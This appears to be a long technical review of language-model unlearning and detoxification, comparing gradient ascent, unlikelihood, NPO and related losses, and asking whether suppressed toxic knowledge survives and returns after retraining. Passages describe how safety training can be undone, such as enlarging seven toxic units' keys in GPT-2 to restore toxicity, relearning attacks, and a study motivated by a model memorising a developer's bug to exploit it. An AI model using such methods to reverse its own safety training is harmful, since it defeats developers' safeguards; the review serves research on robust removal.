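Jiang and colleagues also found that unlikelihood can push up an unwanted token when there are several at once. The push down on one of them is

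its own probability × (1 - sum of p' / (1 - p') over the other unwanted tokens)

where p' is the probability of each of the others. The bracket becomes negative if one of the others has a probability above one half. A loss on a single toxic reply has only one unwanted token per position, but a dataset may contain several toxic replies to the same prompt.

Suppose a batch penalises both "stupid" and "ugly" after "You are", and the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.60, "ugly" 0.10, "right" 0.20 and "xylem" 0.10. One unlikelihood step lowers "stupid" to 0.41 but raises "ugly" to 0.12. One gradient-ascent step does the reverse, lowering "ugly" to 0.04 but raising "stupid" to 0.61. Both problems should fade with further steps as the probability of "stupid" falls below 0.5, though gradient ascent starts more slowly.

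Experiments by Jiang and colleagues also show that a loss with a lower limit can still ruin a model's text. To reduce repetition, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with the token-level penalty and then the sequence-level one. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model often wrote ungrammatical strings such as "blind blind blind blind", so they had to cut the rate to a tenth of that. Their own loss, which compares each unwanted token directly with the correct one, didn't have this problem even at a rate of 0.0001.

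They attribute the failure to uncertainty. The sequence-level penalty lowers the probability of words the model has repeated, without providing a target for what should replace them. Later in a continuation, the chosen word was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. In the collapse under gradient ascent, by contrast, Gu and colleagues found that models were highly confident in irrelevant tokens.

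## How was gradient-ascent unlearning made more stable, and which remedies were already known?

Unlearning researchers have tried four main ways to keep gradient ascent from ruining a model. They train on other text at the same time, weaken the penalty as it takes effect, penalise only some of the tokens, or train the model to produce a different output. Dialogue researchers had used a version of each by 2022. The main new idea is to compare the model being trained with its original version, which the 2019 methods didn't do.

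### Training on retained data

Gradient difference adds ordinary likelihood training on the retain set to gradient ascent on the forget set:

loss = log p(forget text) - λ × log p(retained text)

This is a rediscovery. He and Glass's 2019 objective had the same two parts.

A KL penalty also uses retained text, but compares the model's predictions with those of the original model. At each position it is

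KL penalty = sum over all tokens of p₀(token) × log(p₀(token) / p(token))

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p the current one. Suppose the retained text reads "You are so kind" and the original model gave "kind" a probability of 0.44. Likelihood training pushes "kind" towards 1. The KL penalty tries to hold it at 0.44, and to hold "late" and "tall" where they were too. Its push on each logit is p₀ - p, which is zero at the start, so it resists damage only once some has occurred. The normal loss of Yao and colleagues is a penalty of this kind. The 2019 dialogue objectives had nothing like it.

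Neither term is a reliable safeguard when unlearning is repeated. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated a series of takedown requests by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ten Project Gutenberg books, then making it forget them one at a time. Their version of gradient difference follows Yao and colleagues and combines gradient ascent on the book being unlearned, likelihood training on mismatched passages from other books, and a KL penalty.

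They tested general ability with MMLU and MT-Bench. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, where guessing scores about 0.25. MT-Bench is a set of conversations in which another model scores the answers out of ten. The table includes negative preference optimization (NPO), the loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

| Method | MMLU, 1 book | MMLU, 5 books | MMLU, 10 books | MT-Bench, 5 books | MT-Bench, 10 books |
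|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 7.57 | 7.43 |
| Gradient difference | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 4.94 | 4.48 |
| Subtracting task vectors | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0 | 8.19 | 3.92 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 8.03 | 8.00 |
| Dou and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 8.14 | 8.02 |

By the fifth book, gradient ascent had more than halved the model's score on the MMLU exam, though the model could still hold a conversation. Gradient difference barely changed the MMLU score, but the conversation score dropped from 8.03 to 4.94 between the fourth book and the fifth, which a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed. On a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, gradient ascent had reduced both scores to zero after four books. Gradient difference again lowered the conversation score at the fifth book, from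 7.24 to 2.84, while the MMLU score stayed at 0.61.

Subtracting task vectors also destroyed the Llama model by the ninth book, though it had done little harm when Ilharco and colleagues did it once at a carefully chosen strength. Dou and colleagues propose a gentler form of this subtraction, which changes only the weights with the largest gradients and mixes in mismatched passages while training the copy that it will subtract.

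Despite all this damage, the methods caused little forgetting. When the Llama model continued passages from *Pride and Prejudice*, the fifth book, its word overlap with the real text was 0.271 before unlearning, 0.242 after gradient ascent and 0.262 after gradient difference. The original model scored 0.235 on books outside the fine-tuning data, so there was little memorised text to remove.

A positive term can fail when its gradient points against the forgetting gradient. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, measured how often this happens when an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is trained on the sum of gradient ascent on harmful answers, a KL penalty and likelihood training on retained data. About 22 percent of the updates went against the KL penalty, and about 20 percent went against the forgetting objective.

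Their remedy takes each of the three gradients, removes the part that lies along the other two, and averages what is left. A small enough step in the resulting direction improves all three losses. He and Glass used no comparable remedy and only alternated negative and positive updates.

### Making the push fade

NPO starts from DPO, the method that trains on pairs of accepted and rejected replies, and drops the accepted reply. What remains is

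loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives the whole unwanted answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2 × p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. W then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. A larger β makes W shrink faster, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

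Unlikelihood also multiplies the gradient-ascent update by a weight, p / (1 - p). The table compares the two for a one-token answer that the original model gave a probability of 0.5. Dou and colleagues used a β of 0.4.

| Current probability | Unlikelihood | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

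With β at 1, both weights end up proportional to p. With a smaller β, NPO keeps pushing for much longer.

The more important difference is that unlikelihood weights a token by its absolute probability, while NPO weights it by how that probability compares with its value before unlearning. If a token starts at a probability of 0.001, unlikelihood hardly affects it, but NPO starts at full strength. This makes NPO better suited to text the model already seldom produces, such as a private fact.

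NPO also gives every token in an answer the same weight, based on how much less likely the whole answer has become. If every token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely, the answer becomes about a million times less likely. At a β of 0.4, each token gets a weight of about 0.008, even a word that still has a probability of 0.45. Unlikelihood would still push that word down at nearly the full gradient-ascent rate. NPO may therefore do less harm to predictable words like "you" and "are", though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

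The unlikelihood loss already had this fading in 2019. So did the formula from which He and Glass derived their update, but their training loop did not. In 2024, NPO added the comparison with the original model, which it took from DPO.

### Results on TOFU

TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, has become the usual one for comparing these losses. No model can have seen these authors in pretraining, so researchers can fine-tune one model on all of them and another on only those to be retained. The second is a true retrained model, and producing it takes little compute.

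TOFU's two main scores are forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value from the test against the retrained model, with 0.05 as the pass mark. The test uses a score based on the probabilities that the two models give to right and wrong answers. Model utility combines scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on forgetting ten authors, only the versions of NPO scored above 0.05. With 20 authors, only NPO combined with likelihood training on retained data passed that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. With half of the authors, this combination scored only about 0.001 at its default settings, but it passed when Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retained data to 5. A weight of 12 was enough to forget 90 percent of the authors.

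Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the positive term improved forgetting as well as utility. With 20 authors to forget, forget quality rose as the term's weight increased from 0 to 2, but was lower again at a weight of 5. They attribute the improvement to the retained data preserving the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then writes a fluent answer with the wrong details, as a retrained model does. For a real person's biography, a fluent false answer could be worse than a refusal, but it scores better on TOFU.

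These results show each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This makes every method look better, especially gradient ascent, because its peak is brief.

### The unlikelihood loss under another name

The second part of Pan and colleagues' method is a replacement for gradient ascent that they call unlearning cross-entropy:

loss = -log(1 - (1 - ε) × p)

When ε is zero, this is exactly the unlikelihood loss that Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019. Pan and colleagues present it as their own design and don't cite that work. Their small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is 1, but it also weakens the push on memorised tokens, where unlikelihood has an advantage over gradient ascent. If ε were 0.01, the push on the logit of a token with probability 0.999 would drop from 0.999 to 0.09.

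Their experiment is still valuable because it compares this loss with gradient ascent on harmful answers while keeping the rest of the method the same. In the table, "balanced" means the update that avoids conflicts between the gradients. Toxicity is an average classifier score, and the last column is an error score on retained text, computed much like perplexity.

| Loss on harmful answers | Combined with retained data | Harmful replies | Toxicity | Error on retained text |
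|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 79.2% | 0.095 | 1.75 |
| None, fine-tuned afresh on retained data | – | 53.9% | 0.058 | 1.89 |
| Gradient ascent | Weighted sum | 5.5% | 0.019 | 1.88 |
| Gradient ascent | Balanced | 3.6% | 0.014 | 4.27 |
| Gradient ascent, smaller steps | Balanced | 5.1% | 0.018 | 1.92 |
| Bounded loss | Balanced | 3.5% | 0.007 | 1.69 |
| Bounded loss | Not combined | 3.4% | 0.007 | 5.08 |

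With the balanced update, gradient ascent and the bounded loss suppressed harmful replies about equally well, but gradient ascent more than doubled the error on retained text. Smaller steps removed most of the added error but left slightly more harmful replies. The bounded loss therefore makes it easier to find settings that work, though gradient ascent can come fairly close with carefully chosen settings.

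In the last row, the bounded loss without retained data damaged retained text more than gradient ascent with retained data did, so bounding the loss did not make up for the missing positive term on retained data.

The second row also shows that all these methods are far from unlearning in the strict sense, which would mean matching a model retrained without the forget set. That retrained model still gave harmful replies 54 percent of the time. Cutting the rate to 3.5 percent successfully suppresses harmful replies, but it goes far below the retrained model's rate.

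### Penalising only some tokens

A forget set contains many ordinary words that the model doesn't need to forget, such as "was born in" in a sentence where only the name of an author's birthplace is private. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) divides each answer into unwanted words and general words, and penalises only the unwanted ones.

They tried two ways of dividing the words into general and unwanted. One was to ask ChatGPT. The other was to hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it from the rest. Words it predicted correctly counted as general, and the others as unwanted.

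He and Glass had the same idea in 2019, when they exempted the seven most frequent tokens in their list of malicious sentences from the penalty. Zhou and colleagues don't cite them, but say that exempting only function words such as "the" and "is" would help. *Don't Say That!* also allowed a separate weight for every penalised token. The newer methods are better at finding which words to penalise, at least for names and facts. They would be less help with malicious sentences, because DistilBERT's test measures how hard a word is to guess, which has little to do with whether it is harmful.

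Selecting tokens was not enough to preserve the model's utility. On TOFU, with ten authors to forget, NPO without retained data cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11. NPO restricted to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74 percent. The loss on the general words rose during training even though the objective did not penalise them, presumably because the network uses the same weights for both kinds of word.

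Zhou and colleagues therefore made two more changes. They added likelihood training on the general words of the forget set, which is a positive term taken from the negative examples themselves. They also replaced NPO with a loss on the logit of the unwanted token:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + exp(β × (z - z₀)))

Here z is the token's current logit, z₀ is its logit in the original model, and the average is taken over the unwanted words. This loss acts directly only on the unwanted token's logit, whereas gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO also raise the other logits. In the earlier example, five steps of gradient ascent on "stupid" raised the probability of "right" from 0.62 to 0.98. If only the logit of "stupid" fell, "right" could never rise above 0.625, because the other words' probabilities would stay in the same proportion to one another. In a real network, the other logits still move indirectly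 because they depend on the same weights.

Of the methods from the dialogue work, CRINGE is the most similar to that of Zhou and colleagues. Both act on individual logits, but CRINGE compares the unwanted token's logit with that of a likely alternative, while Zhou and colleagues compare it with its own earlier value.

With all three changes, the model kept more than 85 percent of its utility on TOFU when forgetting two or ten authors, and 70 percent when forgetting 20. Results were less clear on a second benchmark, MUSE, which includes a task of forgetting a set of BBC news articles. The table shows how well a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about the articles, with and without likelihood training on retained articles.

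| Method | Retained articles, no positive term | Retained articles, with positive term | Forgotten articles, with positive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 5.9 | 21.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 43.7 | 54.7 |

The original model scored 54.6 on the retained articles and 63.7 on the forgotten ones. A retrained model scored 55.3 and 31.7.

Without a positive term, all of these losses, even the ones designed to be gentle, wiped out the model's knowledge of the retained articles. When a positive term was added, NPO, whose push to forget fades, kept about seven times as much of that knowledge as gradient ascent did. But NPO also kept more of what it should have forgotten than the retrained model did. Token selection kept hardly any more retained knowledge than NPO and forgot less. Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to a test of whether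 an attacker can tell that the articles to be forgotten were in the training data, and on that test their method came much closer to the retrained model than NPO did.

### Supplying another answer

The simplest replacement response to train a model on is "I don't know", but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to answer common-sense questions with "I don't know" too.

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forget example with several normal ones that resemble it. Label smoothing is an older technique that spreads a training target over several labels instead of putting all of it on one. Here the labels are the forget example and K - 1 normal examples, and a smoothing rate r sets their weights:

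- the forget example has the weight -(1 - r × (K - 1)/K)
- each normal example has the weight -r/K

A negative weight means gradient ascent and a positive weight means ordinary training. At r = 0, the method is plain gradient ascent. With four normal examples and r = -2, the forget example has a weight of -2.6 and each normal example has a weight of +0.4. These weights imply that the model learns the normal examples only if r is negative, and that a positive r slightly penalises them too.

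With a negative r, the method is essentially gradient difference with better-chosen positive examples. In 2019, Margaret Li and colleagues similarly trained on acceptable sentences worded much like the contradictions they were penalising. CRINGE goes further by providing an alternative for each unwanted token, but it takes that alternative from the model's own top-ranked tokens. Pang and colleagues select normal examples from the retain set or have GPT-4o-mini write them, which is safer but takes more work.

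The source of the normal examples mattered more than the smoothing. On TOFU, with two authors to forget and normal examples from the retain set, Llama 2 had a forget quality of 0.007 with either smoothing or plain gradient ascent. With examples from GPT-4o-mini, the best forget quality was 0.27, well above the 0.05 threshold. OPT, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters, improved from 0.05 to 0.40 even with retain-set examples. The best r differed between models, so a developer would have to search for it each time.

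Smoothing did not reliably prevent collapse. Pang and colleagues trained models to forget 400 passages from a Harry Potter novel. Gradient ascent raised Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.0 to 47.3, and smoothing with r at -0.4 limited it to 11.5. On OPT, gradient ascent raised perplexity from 15.6 to about 10⁷¹. The lowest value reported with smoothing was about 670,000, which is far worse than random guessing. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty kept OPT's perplexity at 16.2 but was much less effective at making the model forget the book.

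The paper also counts its result on MUSE's news articles as a success because the score on retained articles stayed above zero, although it fell from 55.2 to 1.9.

### Comparisons in 2026

In July 2026, *Crossing the Margin Cliff* compared 14 methods for making a model forget 20 authors from TOFU. The figures below are for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The first column averages four measures of how much the model still knows about those authors, so lower is better.

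| Method | Remaining knowledge | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting internal representations (RMU) | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gradient difference | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Imitating a flattened copy of the model (UNDIAL) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| NPO without the original model (SimNPO) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| The loss from *Unlearning That Lasts* | 0.71 | 0.58 |

NPO removed somewhat more knowledge than gradient difference but lost considerably more utility, so neither is plainly better at this size, though gradient difference did much worse at eight billion parameters. RMU, which interferes with the model's internal representations of the forgotten text, scored better than both on forgetting and utility. PDU had the lowest score for remaining knowledge, 0.02, but its model had a utility of zero.

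Seven of the 14 methods are later variants of NPO, meant to make its forgetting harder to undo. Four scored almost the same as NPO on both measures. The other three kept more utility, but also much more of the knowledge they were meant to remove. The comparison leaves out the unlikelihood loss, token selection and label smoothing, so their rank among current methods is unknown.

None of the 14 methods passed TOFU's test of forget quality. The best had a p-value of about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues had reported that NPO with retained data passed on the same task, but they used a larger model and took the result from its best epoch.

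The paper's own remedy reverses part of the trend towards fading losses. It compares the log-probability of the correct token with that of its strongest competitor, and keeps pushing until the gap is as low as in a retrained model:

loss = (1/κ) × log(1 + exp(κ × (gap - gap in the retrained model)))

The push depends on the distance to this target, not on the token's probability, so it stays strong on tokens that are already unlikely and fades only beyond the target. He and Glass's threshold for ending the updates served a similar purpose. Adding the new loss reduced the remaining knowledge for all 14 methods, but it also cut average utility from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same program scored the models before and after.

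## Does lowering the probability of toxic text remove what the model learned?

A model can give a text low probability either because it never learned the text or because it learned to avoid it. For example, if each character of a password is one of 26 letters, a model that has never seen the password gives every letter a probability of about 1/26, or 3.8 percent, at each position. A model trained against the password gives the correct letter a probability near zero and each of the other 25 about 4 percent. The second model is much less likely to write the password, but anyone who can see its probabilities can recover the password by picking the least likely letter at each position. The model has to store the password to avoid that string and no others.

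Insults have more in common with one another than passwords do, so a model can avoid many of them with a general rule. But to apply that rule, the network must still distinguish insults from ordinary remarks internally.

### Passwords seen only as negative examples

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger tested whether a model can use this kind of knowledge. He was worried about a model that finds and exploits a bug in its developer's code. If the developer penalises the model for this, the model may memorise the bug to avoid it.

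Roger used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26. The training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords, which taught it the format.
2. Roger used DPO to push the model away from 2,560 negative passwords, which served as the rejected texts.
3. He then also trained the model to write 95 percent of those negative passwords whenever the text began with a special "reverse" prefix.

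The other 128 negative passwords appeared only as text to avoid. After the "reverse" prefix, the model nevertheless gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3 percent, which is 13 percent above the chance level of 3.8 percent. The effect was statistically significant over eight runs. Roger measured it at the best moment in the third phase, which favours a positive result, but new random passwords measured in the same way stayed slightly below chance.

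The effect is small. It makes a whole 16-token password about seven times as likely as a random guess would, but the probability is still only about one in 6 × 10²¹. It appeared only in some models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the negative ones. Roger had to use different prefixes for the two tasks and freeze the first half of the network. Most importantly, he trained the model directly to reproduce most of the text it had learned to avoid, which no developer would do with insults. The experiment shows that a model can learn usable information from purely negative examples, but not that this happens in ordinary detoxification.

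### Toxic directions after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for what remains of toxicity in GPT-2 Medium after training makes toxic text less likely. Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 units, and each unit has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The layer compares the key with the network's running summary of the text, and the better they match, the more of the value it adds to the summary. Adding a value makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

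To find the units involved in toxicity, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and it separated toxic from harmless comments with 94 percent accuracy. They then searched for values pointing in the same direction as the classifier. Some of these promoted swear words, and one promoted words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Subtracting one such value from the last layer's summary lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305 on an especially difficult set of prompts.

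Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights barely changed, and the toxic values were almost identical to the originals, but the text activated them less strongly. If a toxic value adds 1.5 to the logit of "stupid" per unit of activation, it adds 3 at an activation of 2 but only 0.3 at an activation of 0.2. Activation fell because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together moved the summary away from the keys of the toxic units.

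Lee and colleagues then multiplied the keys of just seven toxic units by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its original level, with no further training and no rise in perplexity. This is good evidence that the toxic units still worked, but weaker evidence that the change exactly undid DPO. Enlarging the same seven keys in the original model might have made it more toxic too, and their comparison doesn't include that test.

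Lee and colleagues mention unlikelihood training as an option when only negative examples are available, but didn't test it. They suspect that preference training made such small and widely spread changes to the weights because it penalises departures from the original model. The unlikelihood loss has no such penalty, so it could change the weights more, or in fewer places. They contrast their result with an earlier study of ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned a "wrapper" in its late layers.

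There is still reason to expect a similar result from unlikelihood training, because the gradient on a unit's value is proportional to the unit's activation. Once training has made a toxic unit inactive, its value receives almost no gradient and barely changes, whichever loss the developer uses. Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiments also suggest that the model keeps its knowledge of toxicity, since unlikelihood training left their model good at recognising toxic comments.

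### What comes back after brief retraining

Researchers usually test gradient-ascent unlearning by training the unlearned model a little more and seeing what returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made Yi-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model, forget scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of 100 requests. They then fine-tuned it briefly on the forgotten text. The table shows the results for plain gradient ascent at three learning rates. Internal drift measures how far the model's activations on the forgotten text have moved from those of the original model.

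| Learning rate | Stage | Accuracy, forgotten text | Accuracy, retained text | Internal drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0 |
| 0.000003 | Unlearned | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.6 |
| 0.000003 | Retrained | 80.8% | 65.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | Unlearned | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 |
| 0.000005 | Retrained | 80.0% | 65.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | Unlearned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 133 |
| 0.00003 | Retrained | 2.1% | 1.8% | 105 |

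At the two lower rates, the model appeared ruined but recovered completely after retraining on the forgotten text. Its accuracy on retained text rose from 6.2 to 65.0 percent even though the retraining included none of that text, so this ability must have survived the apparent collapse. The model may have relearned the forgotten text itself, since it was retrained on it. At the highest rate, retraining recovered nothing, but the model had lost everything else along with the forgotten text.

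In these runs, gradient ascent either suppressed the text without removing it or destroyed the model. A variant that also trained on retained data and changed only the most influential weights came closer to real removal. Its accuracy on forgotten text fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and recovered only to 31.5 percent after retraining, while accuracy on retained text ended at 53.5 percent. However, this retraining used unrelated text, which is a much weaker test than the main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

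Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether forgotten facts remain in a model's weights without teaching it those facts again. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to forget a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so any answers that return must have remained in the weights.

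They tuned gradient difference so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by at most 5 percent. Retraining brought accuracy on the untouched facts back to at least 88 percent of the original model's, and the other methods they tested did no better at removing facts learned in pretraining. The 88 percent somewhat overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 60 percent, guessing among four options would count as 42 percent recovery. Even so, most of the knowledge above the level of guessing returned.

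Deeb and Roger found the opposite for facts learned in fine-tuning. When they taught the model random birthdays and then applied gradient difference, recovery stayed below 35 percent, not far above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that handle images and text, which forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. This difference matters for toxicity because a language model learns most of its abusive language in pretraining.

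They also checked that their test can detect hidden facts. They taught the birthdays to only the first half of the network, froze that half, and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the frozen layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83 percent.

Benchmarks of fine-tuned facts don't always show lasting removal, though. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* tested unlearned models on TOFU, the set of invented authors, by retraining them on 20 forgotten examples. Answers to other forgotten questions substantially returned for all 14 unlearning methods. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the retraining examples may give away part of those answers. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also found rapid recovery on TOFU after plain gradient ascent, but it retrained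 on the forget set itself.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* found that a forgotten answer returned more easily when the unlearning method had lowered it less relative to its strongest competitor. This suggests that the effect of the unlikelihood loss should be especially easy to reverse, because its push fades early. None of these studies tested that prediction or retrained a model that had unlearned toxic text.

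*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is fragile because existing methods mainly change the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most, and further training easily restores those. The paper proposes a method that targets the minor directions, where changes are harder to reverse. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by its method doesn't resurface after further training on retained data, which is a milder test than training on part of the forget set.

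### Why reversing the gradient does not reverse training

If gradient ascent undid training, its result shouldn't depend on when the model learned the unwanted text. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, tested this by fine-tuning models in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They trained four versions, each with the refusal stage in a different position and the other three stages in the same order, and then used gradient ascent to make every version forget the refusals. Without the refusal stage, all four versions have the same training history, so a perfect method would turn them into the same model.

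Gradient ascent didn't simply reverse the earlier training, and its effect depended on when the model had learned the refusals. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Within model families of various sizes, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the refusals came last, although reversing the training should have been easiest then. Part of the reason may be that freshly learned replies have probabilities near 1, where the gradients are small. But this can't fully explain the result, since some models that began with nearly identical predictions also diverged.

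Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. Take a model with one weight θ and one example to forget, with input 1 and target y. The loss is (θ - y)², and a step of gradient ascent with learning rate η is

θ ← θ + 2η × (θ - y)

Two models that learned the same data in different orders will have slightly different weights. Subtracting one model's update from the other's shows that each gradient-ascent step multiplies this difference by 1 + 2η. With η at 0.05, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps, so the two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model. A language model's loss doesn't generally produce this exponential growth, because the gradient on each logit is bounded, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiments. The argument also applies only to methods that use the forget set alone.

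Training order also affected whether penalising one wording of an answer made another wording less likely. In a smaller experiment, researchers taught a model two wordings of each unsafe answer and applied gradient ascent to one. After four of six training orders, only the penalised wording became less likely. After the other two, both did. A developer who penalises one insult therefore can't assume that its paraphrases will also become less likely.

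The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* makes the stronger claim that gradient ascent leaves a model's internal representations largely intact. It cites *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) as the most direct theoretical evidence, but this overstates what that paper shows. The paper's main proofs concern logistic regression, and its experiments compare the predictions of image classifiers, not their representations. The measurements of internal drift in Yi-6B are better evidence for the survey's claim, but they support it only at moderate learning rates.

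Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that overlap between the forget set and the retain set can make gradient ascent move a model away from the retrained one from the first step. In the simplest case, every example in both sets has the same effect on the model. Removing some of them changes nothing, so the retrained model is identical to the original and no unlearning is needed. But if the objective adds the loss on retained examples and subtracts the loss on forgotten ones, the two cancel, and the usual penalty on large weights then pulls the weight to zero.

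Similarly, a model retrained without a random sample of its data should do about as well on that sample as on any other unseen data. For a sample of 1,000 examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five points or more is at most 1.3 percent. Driving accuracy on the sample towards zero therefore fails to match the retrained model. In the image experiments, gradient ascent mostly either broke the classifier or barely changed it. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) also describes the paper as a result about dependence between the two sets. Toxic and harmless posts share most of their vocabulary, so this dependence is likely to be a serious problem for toxic text.

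### Knowledge that a chatbot needs

Unlearning fails if the model produces the text less often but retains what it learned. If someone has a legal right to have their address deleted, it isn't enough that the model rarely prints it. The same result can be a success for detoxification, because a chatbot that had forgotten abusive language would be worse at recognising and answering it, and would struggle to explain to someone learning English why a phrase is offensive.

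Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing even dangerous knowledge from a model, since making it hard enough to reach might be sufficient. They still prefer removal because developers tend to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach.

The two aims also call for different replies. Gu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" often refused questions about forgotten material while still knowing much of it, which they count as masked knowledge. When a user asks a chatbot for insults, however, the developer wants it to know the words and decline to use them. Gradient-ascent methods tend to produce repeated symbols, which reveal no forgotten material but don't help someone who has just received abuse and asks what to do about it.

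This defence covers a model's knowledge of what abuse looks like, but not an easily restored readiness to produce it. Enlarging seven keys in GPT-2 made it produce toxic replies again. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls the weights and can retest the model after every update. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can make that kind of change, and a developer who fine-tunes the model for another purpose might partly undo the detoxification without meaning to.
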